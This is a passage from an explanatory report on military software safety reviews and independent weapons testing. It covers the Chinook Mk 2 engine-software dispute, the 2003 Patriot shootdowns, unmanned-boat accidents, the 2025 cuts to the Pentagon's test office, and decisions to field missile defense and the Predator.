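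The ministry's test establishment at Boscombe Down gave the job of verifying the FADEC software by static analysis to an outside company, EDS-Scicon. The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) reports that EDS-Scicon sorted the anomalies it found into four categories and expected well-developed software to have few or none in the most significant one. After analysing 18 percent of the code, it had found 21 anomalies in that category and 154 in the next. It stopped because the way the software was written made a full static analysis impossible.

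If the rest of the code was similar, the whole program had about 117 anomalies of the most significant kind. This estimate is rough because the first 18 percent may not have been typical.

The ministry gave Parliament a milder account. A minister said that the company had reviewed 17 percent of the code and made 485 observations, none of which was considered safety critical and most of which concerned errors in the documentation (Hansard, 1997). Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* reports about 240 anomalies in the main control channel, 80 in the backup and 150 in the traceability of the documents, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's "most". The two accounts could still agree if many of the anomalies in the two channels were mismatches between the code and its description.

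Documentation errors can be harmful because, if the documents describe the code wrongly, a reviewer cannot tell whether the code does what its designers intended.

### The decision to fly the Chinook

In October 1993 Boscombe Down told the ministry that it could not recommend releasing the Mk 2, because of the "unquantifiable risk associated with the unverifiable nature of the FADEC software". It considered rewriting the software essential, but recommended precautions in case the Royal Air Force (RAF) had to fly the helicopter first.

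Sir Donald Spiers, the official responsible for clearing military aircraft, signed an interim release on November 9, 1993. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the release made Boscombe Down's precautions mandatory. Crews had to run extra checks before takeoff, land as soon as possible if an engine behaved oddly, and fly at no more than 18 tonnes, the weight at which a Chinook can normally stay up on one engine. The weight limit cut the load by about a quarter from the original requirement, but 90 percent of operations were within it anyway.

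The ministry had a reasonable case. Boscombe Down's own policy required static analysis, but no defense standard did. Software that one method cannot check is not necessarily faulty, and the company responsible for the design had reviewed every anomaly and found no threat to airworthiness. The auditors noted that the ministry had the right to weigh its testers' advice against other factors.

The opinion that replaced the outside review was weak evidence because it came from Textron Lycoming, the design authority for FADEC, which was vouching for its own product. The company was also in dispute with the ministry over a Chinook damaged in 1989 during a test of an early version of the same system, and it paid just over $3 million in compensation in 1995. Computer Weekly pointed out in its evidence to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that the ministry trusted the company's assurances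 on the software while contesting them in arbitration. The weight limit protected a crew that lost one engine, but the controls of both engines ran the same software, so a software fault might affect both.

In 2000 the committee sided with the testers. It was surprised that the ministry had paid for independent expert advice and then moved to full release without following it, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. The ministry rejected the criticism.

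It is less clear whether the ministry overruled Boscombe Down in order to meet a deadline. Philip and colleagues describe the changeover to the new helicopter as "fraught and to some degree chaotic", with upgraded aircraft coming back late and the RAF under pressure to keep Chinooks flying. Computer Weekly argued that the ministry refused a rewrite because it would have disrupted the upgrade. The National Audit Office did not give that reason and recorded the upgrade as on time. At least one senior RAF officer was impatient. Campaign4Change, a campaigning journalist's website, quotes the officer's draft memo from June 1994, which complained that Boscombe Down's "ongoing stance" contrasted with the front line's efforts to bring the aircraft into service.

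### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

That memo came days after Chinook ZD576 crashed on June 2, 1994. The helicopter was flying from Northern Ireland to Fort George, near Inverness, with 25 members of the province's security and intelligence community when it hit a cloud-covered hill on the Mull of Kintyre, in western Scotland. All 29 people aboard died. The helicopter had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade and had joined its detachment two days earlier.

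Lord Jauncey, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into the crash, said in a speech recorded in Hansard that Boscombe Down had stopped flying its own Chinooks the day before the crash, after a problem it could not trace. Flying there did not resume until October. Philip and colleagues consider this less significant. They say pauses in test flying were not unusual and did not cancel the clearance that operational crews already had.

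Nobody has proved what caused the crash. The helicopter had no voice or data recorder, and fire destroyed or damaged much of the wreckage. The accident investigator found signs that both engines were running normally, which counts against an engine-control failure. He found no evidence of any other malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly a faulty radar altimeter. But he could not confirm that the helicopter was working properly before impact, or rule out a jam in the flight controls. Some of the Lords' witnesses thought a jam was the most likely explanation, which would not have been a fault in the engine software.

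The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had probably chosen too slow a climb, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed the board's report declared both pilots grossly negligent, although RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The 2011 review concluded that this standard had not been met, and the government set the finding aside. In a statement carried by Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011), the Defence Secretary said that the exact cause would never be known and that the review gave no support to claims of a cover-up. In July 2026, Morning Star's *MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families* reported that some families still wanted a public inquiry led by a judge.

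The Chinook case is a well-documented example of an overruled safety review, but it is not a proven software accident, because clearing the pilots of negligence did not establish that the software was at fault.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. By November 1997 the RAF had logged 519 incidents of all kinds on the Mk 2. Seventy involved FADEC, and the ministry attributed 17 of those to software faults. The manufacturer made nine changes to the software after the crash, including one to prevent an engine from shutting down (Hansard, 2001). But a minister told Parliament that FADEC had never caused an accident (Hansard, 1999). The ministry lifted the last weight restrictions in September 1998, after further analysis of the improved software.

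Campaigners and officials also disagree about what the first release meant. The Chinook Justice Campaign, a group seeking a new inquiry, argues that an "interim" release meant nobody should rely on the aircraft. Philip and colleagues present restricted releases as common practice, with limits lifted as trials progress. Their reading is more plausible because the release came with detailed flying instructions. But it also means that crews were carrying passengers while testers were still finding out how the helicopter behaved.

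### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system failed to engage a Scud at Dhahran in 1991. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of March 22–23, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

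A Defense Science Board task force (2005) examined the Patriot's performance. The system had done its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But its computers had classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and another as a missile that homes in on radars. The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and it identified three broad weaknesses.

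The system that identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded query and expecting a coded answer "performed very poorly", as many training exercises had already shown. The task force was puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. Patriot batteries were also poorly connected to other radars and command posts, so a crew might have nobody to ask about an unexpected target. Finally, the Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

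Heavy automation makes sense when a barrage of missiles leaves a crew no time to consider each one. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged. The task force estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system made a fatal mistake once in a million observations, three million observations would produce an average of three mistakes and a 95 percent chance of at least one. A test with a thousand friendly aircraft and no mistakes would rule out only error rates above about three in a thousand, so even a good result would have been little help in predicting mistakes in a war on this scale.

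John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, focused on its crews in *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He wrote that the Army had automated much of the operators' job without preparing them to supervise the automation, and that they came to trust it more than its record justified. Supervising takes more expertise than pressing the buttons did, because the operator has to recognize the rare occasion when the computer is wrong. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had already admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

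Under the safety tables, a designer who gives a human operator the power to cancel a launch can call the software semi-autonomous. But an operator who has a few seconds to decide, no second source of information and years of training to trust the computer is hardly an independent safeguard. The rating depends on the training as much as on the code, and it can become wrong even if the software does not change.

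The Patriot was only partly to blame. The British investigation, as reported by The Register (2004), found that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and that the American crew was inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped it recognize the aircraft. The Defense Science Board did not trace either shootdown to a compressed schedule. The identification fault had been known for years and had no scheduled repair date.

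### The Navy's unmanned-boat accidents

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter David Jeans reported that two unmanned boats, built by the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had collided the month before during a Navy test off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, the other ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rode up over the other, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

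A few weeks before the collision, another accident came closer to killing someone. A support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

Reuters, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood by the safety of its product.

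Software probably contributed, but how much is uncertain. In the collision, a software fault may explain why the first boat stalled, but not why the second failed to avoid it. The second boat's sensors, software or operators, or the rules of the exercise, could have been at fault. With the towed boat, the software's role depends on whether it started the engine by itself or carried out a command that somebody sent by mistake.

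The Navy had reasons to hurry, but they are not evidence that anyone skipped a safety check. It saw itself in a race with China, and Congress had just provided nearly $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems, according to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology*. Trials are also meant to find faults, and a collision between two empty boats can reveal one with little risk to people. The towing accident is harder to excuse, because the hazard was foreseeable and a person was a rope's length away. A switch that physically disconnects the engine during a tow would protect the captain from both software faults and mistaken commands.

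### Recognizing a hollow review

A complete safety file can still be weak evidence that the software is safe. A reviewer should first check who signed for each serious hazard and whether its rating changed shortly before the signature. If the rated likelihood of a collision fell from "remote" to "improbable" in the last month, responsibility for accepting the risk moved down from the program executive officer to the program manager. The file should contain a new test or analysis that justifies the change.

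Splitting a hazard has a similar effect. In the standard's example figures, a two-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mishap over the life of a boat is a high risk. If the engineers list it as four separate hazards, each with a chance of five in ten thousand, each rates only as serious, and the top acquisition official no longer has to sign, even though the sailors are in just as much danger. A reader can catch this by adding up the probabilities of hazards that end in the same accident.

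Reviewers can also check how the program closed its worst hazards. The standard's order of preference is to remove a hazard by design, then add a safety device, then a warning, and only then rely on procedures and training. It advises against using procedures as the sole protection when a mishap could kill. A rule such as "Operators will not send commands during a tow" is easy to write but fails when somebody forgets it. Following a procedure can even trigger the hazard, as when the crew of the Osprey that crashed in December 2000 followed the manual and kept pressing the reset button. If a procedure relies on a person stepping in, the file should include evidence that testers timed ordinary operators doing it.

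The last thing to look for in a review file is disagreement, because reviewers of complicated software rarely all agree and a file with no objections may be missing some. Boscombe Down's refusal and the ministry's reasons for overruling it are both on record, so people can still argue about the decision more than thirty years later. The inquiry into the crash was handled worse, because when officials first presented its findings to the Defence Secretary, they did not tell him that the board and the senior officers had disagreed about the pilots, or how high the standard of proof was.

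## Independent operational testing and the decision to field

British officials put the Chinook Mk 2 into service against their testers' advice. American officials can also field a system that has done badly in its operational test, but for the largest weapon programs, Congress requires someone outside the program to report the result to lawmakers first.

### Why Congress created the test office

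The M16 rifle jammed in combat in Vietnam, and troops died with useless weapons. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, writes in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the military had rushed the rifle into the war with ammunition and jamming problems that testing had left unresolved. Later, the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create an independent test office, according to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

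Three years later, Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* describes the dispute behind that change, in which Air Force Colonel James Burton spent years trying to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at its Bradley Fighting Vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition as it would be in combat.

The office runs few tests itself. It can send observers to the services' tests, and it analyzes the data and reaches its own conclusions. By law its Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, so the office does not judge a design it helped to fix.

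### What the law requires before full production

For a major weapon program, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out a fixed order of events:

1. The Director approves the operational test plan in writing, including its funding. Testing may not start before that.
2. The service's testers carry out the test. They normally use weapons from a small first batch, called low-rate initial production. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs that the department plans for them to do in combat.
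3. The Director reports whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if troops can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable if they can keep it working, with the training, spare parts and repair time they will really have.
4. The Director sends the report to the Defense Secretary and, in exactly the same form, to the congressional defense committees. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

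A study based only on computer models, simulations or program documents does not count as the operational test. A separate section requires realistic live-fire tests before full production.

The law requires a report from the office before a major program enters full production, but it does not require the office's approval. CBS News overstated the requirement in June 2025 when it reported that no weapon can enter full production without the office's signoff. As POGO points out, even if the report is damning, the Secretary can go ahead and Congress can fund the weapon, as both did with the F-35. However, an official cannot lawfully approve full production of a major program while keeping a bad result from Congress.

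An official can also delay the rule by keeping a program in low-rate production, since the rule applies when the program moves beyond that stage. The program can still buy many weapons in the meantime. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1994) found that the department was using low-rate production to buy weapons prematurely. Lockheed Martin had delivered about a thousand F-35s by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

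The law also does not stop the military from using a major new weapon, even in war, before the Director's report is finished. Since 2006, it has required the Director in such cases to report "as soon as practicable" after the decision to use or buy the system.

### The programs outside the rule

These duties apply only to programs defined as major. The law excludes middle-tier programs from that definition so that they can avoid the reviews that slow the traditional route. A $6 billion middle-tier program can therefore begin operational testing without a plan approved by the Director, and enter quantity production without a report to Congress.

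The gap widened in December 2025, when the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 added a third exception to the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*. The exception covers software programs and the hardware that goes with them. Nine months earlier, Hegseth had made the software pathway the preferred route for weapon software. An expensive command-and-control program that takes that route now falls outside the definition too.

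The Director can still put any of these programs on the oversight list, so independent scrutiny of fast programs depends on whether the Director wants to add them and has the staff to watch them.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military officers. According to his memorandum, an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Department of Defense immediately placed the office's senior executives on leave and gave contracting officers seven days to end the office's contractor support. Hegseth estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

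GAO published its audit of the reorganization on June 30, 2026, with these counts of authorized civilian positions:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
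| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had half its original positions. The cyber staff was nearly back to its earlier size, but the group that oversees Army and Marine Corps ground systems had lost three quarters of its positions.

Other accounts start from different totals. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* cites a defense official who said the office had 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. CBS News reported 118 civilian employees. The August 2026 letter from Warren's office cites GAO's briefing slides for 126 authorized civilian positions, a figure Military Times also uses. Some of these figures count people and others count positions, which can be vacant. The larger totals may also include civilians on loan from the services, whom Hegseth sent back. The sources do not reconcile the figures, but the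 differences explain why some headlines put the cut at half the staff and others at three quarters. Going from 94 people to 45, counting military officers, is a 52 percent cut, while going from 126 civilian positions to 30 is a 76 percent cut.

Losing the contractors probably hurt the office more than losing the civilian staff. Even if each of the 59 civilian positions that Hegseth eliminated had cost $300,000 a year, they would account for less than $18 million of the promised $300 million. Most of the rest must have come from contracts. The main contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that also stored the department's raw test data. When its contract stopped, the office's staff had trouble accessing that data for about two months, according to GAO. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they read classified results.

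The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal to two-star generals in dealings with the services. Military Times reported that ordinary program reviewers replaced them, taking on the title in addition to their own work. Reviewers need some standing to get a general to listen when they say the Army's test was inadequate.

### A shorter oversight list

The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs for four years, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. As of February 2026, it included 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

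GAO gives several reasons for the fall of 92 programs, according to Military Times. Some programs had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and in some cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. The fall therefore does not mean that the office abandoned 92 programs that needed watching. But its decisions that oversight was unnecessary are open to question, because an office that has just lost two thirds of its positions will find it easier to reach that conclusion. The number of programs that left the list for that reason would show whether the cuts shortened it.

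The remaining staff had more work even after the office shortened its list of programs. Excluding the front office, each position in the warfare and cyber groups covered an average of 3.7 programs before the cuts. The average rose to roughly 11 in June 2025, because the office did not shorten the list until August, and fell to about 4.6 in January 2026, assuming the list stayed at 173. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their field, or both, and they identified electronic warfare as a gap. GAO concluded that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, although it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

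POGO gives different numbers for the list, a fall from 251 programs to 152, because it counted only those that the office had marked for operational testing. The XM7, the Army's new infantry rifle, lost that mark but stayed on the list for live-fire testing. It lost the mark even though the office's own annual report had given the rifle and its computerized sight a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The office no longer oversees the rifle's operational testing, but the Army can still test the rifle itself.

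An October letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) names other programs, including missile-warning satellites and the Army's new assault aircraft. The Army was trying to speed up the aircraft program before its tests were complete.

GAO identified no system that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, but it did find a higher risk of "undocumented" shortfalls. Critics who write as if the cuts had already hurt someone go beyond the evidence. However, GAO finished its audit only 13 months after the memorandum, when few of the affected weapons could have reached troops, and an undocumented fault is by definition hard for an auditor to find.

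### Whether the office was redundant

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the reorganization removed duplication, returned the office to the job the law gives it and showed more trust in the services. His argument has some merit, since the services already run and evaluate the tests. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), a former senior official said that less safe equipment was unlikely to result, given how much testing the services do, and that a change in test standards would be a greater worry. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama and later the Air Force, valued the office but called it "burdensome". He said its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest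 Broker'*.

The argument that the office is redundant is strongest for tasks the law does not require, such as promoting new test methods, and weakest for judging test results. The service's testers answer to the same leaders who want the weapon, so a second evaluation of the same weapon by an office with no stake in the schedule is useful because it may disagree with the first. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, told the magazine, "You need to have DOT&E to tell you that you tested right." He doubted that the Air Force's testers would have enough influence to get a fault fixed without the office's reports to Congress.

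LaPlante had managed programs that the office criticized, so he had less reason than its former staff to defend it. Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist, said more bluntly, "No testers, no failures." Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, told USNI News that 30 people could not do everything the law requires. The annual report for 2024 alone ran to 498 pages.

The cuts save on salaries but could also delay programs by leaving each reviewer with too many to handle, a possibility a former official raised with DefenseScoop. DOT&E's own *Test and Evaluation Resources* report, from after the cuts, includes a plan to study which expertise the department's test workforce now lacks. It would have been better to do that study before the cuts. Hegseth's memorandum refers to an internal review, but the department had not given Congress the analysis behind the staff ceiling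 or the savings, according to both letters from Warren's office.

*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were triggered partly by the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's proposed missile shield. That remains an allegation, but the cuts have the same effect on oversight whether or not it is true.

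Both Democrats and Republicans expressed doubts. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, said he had questions, and Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican in charge of the House's defense spending bill, called the decision surprising. In the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties. Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* reports that negotiators on that year's spending bill added about $18 million to the White House's request for test activities and asked for a report on the cuts within 60 days. The department had not delivered that report by May 2026.

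### The annual reports disappear from view

The work of the Pentagon's testing office has become harder for outsiders to follow since GAO's audit. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a military access card to see them. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

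The worry is reasonable, since software can now combine scattered facts from thousands of pages in minutes. But the law already lets the Director put sensitive findings in a classified report, and it requires an unclassified version with no restrictions on who may read it. POGO notes that a second law requires the department to post such reports on a public website. Responsible Statecraft found in August that anyone with the direct link could still open many of the removed files.

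Officials have restricted the reports before. The Pentagon stopped posting them online after 2001, a spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity, and the Biden administration dropped a plan to restrict them after a public backlash. Restrictions withhold useful information: the public learned from one of these reports in March 2026 that the F-35 program had needed at least 13 attempts at a single software version.

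Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions about the office by August 26. The administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. Congress had not passed its fiscal 2027 defense policy bill when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed it in September.

### Missile defense in the silos before the tests

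Some weapons are fielded before anyone can judge whether they work. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Defense Department to have a first defense against long-range missiles in place by 2004. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, part of that defense, launches an interceptor from a silo in Alaska or California. In space, the interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that finds the incoming warhead and steers into it.

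The missile defense system had hit its target in five of eight attempts. The most recent attempt had failed days before the announcement, when the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. All eight had used a substitute for the rocket the military planned to field. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already exempted the missile defense program from most of the department's usual acquisition rules.

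Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. In the next two intercept tests, the interceptor failed to launch, in December 2004 because of a software fault and in February 2005 because of a support arm in the silo. An interceptor of the type in the silos first hit a target in September 2006, more than two years after fielding began.

The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, then repeated the pattern by installing interceptors with a new version of the kill vehicle before that version had flown in an intercept test. The new version missed in January 2010 and again in December. Engineers traced the second miss to vibration that disturbed the guidance system in space, which their ground tests had failed to reproduce. The agency stopped deliveries and redesigned the part, and the new kill vehicle first hit a target in June 2014.

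GAO reported in April 2012 that the program had accepted a high degree of concurrency to meet the president's date. The cost of proving the new kill vehicle had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion because the agency had to pay for investigations, a redesign and more flights. The vehicles already delivered, including those in silos, also needed repair. The Army, by contrast, had redesigned THAAD before fielding it.

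By the end of 2023 the system had hit its target in 12 of 20 attempts. Crews would fire several interceptors at each warhead, which sounds reassuring. If each one hits 60 percent of the time and the misses are independent, the chance that four in a row all miss is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.026

or about one in forty. But four interceptors with the same faulty guidance system can all miss for the same reason, and then the second, third and fourth add very little. Building in quantity before testing makes this more likely, because it copies an undiscovered fault into every silo.

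The decision to field the first interceptors is easier to defend than the later decision to install a new kill vehicle before it had flown successfully. In 2004 the United States had no other defense against a long-range missile, North Korea was working on nuclear weapons, and a president could reasonably prefer an interceptor that might not work to none at all. By the time the agency installed the new kill vehicle, the older interceptors were in place and had hit targets, so the country would still have had that defense while it waited for one successful flight.

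The law gave little help because its bar on full production did not name parts of the missile defense system until an amendment in December 2017, a month after the military installed the last of its 44 planned interceptors. The agency later spent about $1.2 billion on another kill vehicle and cancelled it in 2019. The replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, is still in development. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that it had passed two key tests by August 2026, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

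### The Predator before and after its test

The Predator drone went to war much earlier in its development, and most people who used it were glad it did. It is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that circles for many hours and sends live video to the ground. It first flew in 1994, in a demonstration program that let commanders try new technology, and American forces were flying it over Bosnia a year later.

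The Air Force did not run the Predator's operational test until 2000. In October 2001 the independent test office judged the drone neither effective nor suitable. It performed poorly in rain and ice, did not locate targets precisely enough and broke down too often. That same month, a Predator fired missiles in combat over Afghanistan.

The testers and the commanders could both be right because they judged the drone by different standards. The testers compared it with the Air Force's written requirements, which called for dependable coverage in most weather. The commanders compared it with having no live video at all. A drone that worked only on clear days did not meet the requirements, but it was much better than no video. The report was still useful to commanders as a warning not to plan an operation around a Predator on a wet day.

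The drone's weaknesses were also fairly easy and safe to discover in use. When ice brought one down, the crew on the ground knew at once and was unhurt. The Air Force lost many Predators this way, learned from the crashes and kept improving the aircraft.

The Predator's video feed was unencrypted. In December 2009, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had recorded the video with a $26 program. American troops had found the recordings on a captured laptop. Officials had known since the Bosnian campaign that anyone in range with the right receiver could watch the feed, but had assumed that local enemies would not know how. Intercepting the video did not give militants control of the aircraft, but fighters who saw that a drone was watching their house could leave.

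Pilots could not have noticed this fault by flying, because the picture looks the same whether or not an enemy is also watching. It was also slow to fix, since encryption required changes to both the aircraft and the receivers that ground troops carried, and the military expected the work to last until 2014. Adding encryption in 1995 would have delayed a demonstration of a handful of drones, but by 2009 the military had a fleet and had built years of operations around its video.

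### When fielding early and fixing later works

The two cases suggest that fielding software early works when users can see its failures, go back to what they had before, and get repairs quickly. The fire-request application shows how much each condition matters.

Suppose the brigade sends 200 requests a day. Its old system loses 10 of them. The new application should lose none but has a fault that makes it lose 30, and operational testing would take 90 days to find and remove the fault. If the brigade waits, it keeps the old system for those 90 days and loses 10 × 90 = 900 requests. If it takes the application now, its losses depend on how long the soldiers need to notice the fault, how long the contractor needs to repair it, and whether the old system is still there in the meantime:

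| Days to notice | Days to repair | Requests lost if the brigade can go back | Requests lost if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 160 | 360 |
| 45 | 10 | 1,450 | 1,650 |
| 2 | 90 | 960 | 2,760 |

In the first row, fielding early is clearly better than waiting, even with a bad fault. In the second row, it is clearly worse, and keeping the old system hardly helps because soldiers do not go back to it until they know something is wrong. In the third row, the repair takes as long as the test would have, so the brigade gains nothing by fielding early, even if it can go back to the old system.

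The calculation is biased against early fielding because it assumes that the fault exists. If the chance of such a fault were only 30 percent, the worst entry in the table would fall to an average of 828 lost requests, slightly better than waiting. A manager who believes the software is good therefore has an argument for fielding early. But the estimate of that chance should come from developmental tests, and a manager who has also cut those has no sound basis for it.

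The calculation also treats every lost request as equal and recoverable. A soldier can resend a lost request, but a fault that misplaces friendly units can cause irreversible harm, such as a shell landing on a friendly platoon. A good average should not justify fielding software with that kind of fault.

| Fault | Could users see it? | Could they go back? | How long did the repair take? |
|---|---|---|---|
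| Predator lost in bad weather | Yes, at once | Yes, to other aircraft or no video | Gradual improvement over years |
| Predator's open video | No | Only by giving up the video | Until about 2014, by the military's plan |
| Kill vehicle's guidance fault | Only in a rare flight test | Partly, to older interceptors | Three and a half years from the miss to a hit |

Missile defense is the furthest from meeting the first condition. Predator crews learned something on every flight, but an interceptor sits in its silo for years before its first real use, and nobody can tell from that whether its guidance works. Tests are almost the only chance to see a failure. One intercept test in 2017 cost $244 million, so the agency could not test often enough to make up for the lack of daily use.

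Software is usually quicker to repair than hardware, such as the delivered F-35s that need retrofits, but someone has to notice the fault first.

### Judging a fielding decision

A reviewer can start by comparing the date of the fielding decision with the date of the independent report. If the report came later, or no report exists, the official decided without it, and the reviewer should find out why. A middle-tier program may not have been required to produce one. A program that changed pathway or left the oversight list a few months before its operational test deserves closer scrutiny, and its file should include a reason for the change other than workload.

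The version tested matters as much as the date of the test. By 2002, missile defense tests had produced five hits, all with a different rocket from the one to be fielded. If the decision paper cites a test, the reviewer should ask whether the troops are getting the same software, on the same hardware, in the same kind of unit.

The wording of the verdict can also mislead. "The testers found no critical deficiencies" is good news after a demanding test but means little after an easy one, so the law asks the Director for an opinion on the test as well as on the weapon. A decision paper that quotes only the opinion on the weapon may conceal a narrow test. When the office stops covering a program, its absence from the annual report could likewise mean that the program is doing well or that nobody is checking it.

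Officials who decide to field software early should explain how the military will learn of failures and respond to them. Someone has to collect the reports from units, and an official should set in advance the number of lost requests that would send the brigade back to its old system. Keeping the old system in working order until the operational test is over is the cheapest protection available, and the brigade loses it if it has to hand in that system the week the application arrives.

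Finally, the size of the order should fit the test evidence. Buying tablets for one battalion is sensible when testers have seen two weeks of field use. If the program orders enough for eleven divisions on the same evidence, any fault will cost far more to fix, and the officials who approved the order will have a strong reason to call the fault minor.

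## Whether short schedules caused the missing tests

A hurried program can be badly tested for reasons other than its schedule. If the Army cancels the fire-request application's trial with jammed radios because the test range has no jammers, adding six months to the schedule would not restore the trial. A short schedule caused a missing test only if the program would have run the test given more time, and nobody can rerun a program to find out. The best substitutes are comparisons between slow and urgent programs, and studies that cover many programs at once.

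### Other reasons tests go missing

| Cause | What happens to the tests | Would a later date help? |
|---|---|---|
| Short schedule | The manager cuts the trials that come last | Yes |
| Immature technology | Development uses up the time meant for testing | Yes, if engineers can make the technology work |
| Too little money or equipment | No ship, target or test aircraft is available | Only if the money comes too |
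| Weak contractor | Testers get software too faulty to test fully | Somewhat |
| Requirements too high or always changing | Engineers rebuild the software and testers start again | Only if the requirements settle |
| Fear of a bad result | The manager avoids the hard trial | No |

These causes reinforce one another. A contractor that bids too low gets a schedule too short for the work, and in the last year the manager cuts tests to meet a date that was never realistic. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) traces part of the problem to a budget process that rewards programs for awarding large contracts quickly, before anyone knows whether the money and time match the design. Even a written explanation may not separate the causes. On the Osprey, GAO recorded both cost and schedule as reasons for cutting the handling tests.

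Programs can also fail for reasons unrelated to their schedules. In 2011, J. Michael Gilmore, then head of the independent test office, wrote about a study of cancelled Army programs. The Army had spent more than $1 billion a year since 1996 on programs it never finished, not counting the Future Combat System. According to the study, the causes were unconstrained requirements, weak comparisons of alternatives and the loss of skilled staff. Gilmore argued that earlier testing might have exposed these problems while they were still cheap to fix.

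### The GPS control system that took fifteen years

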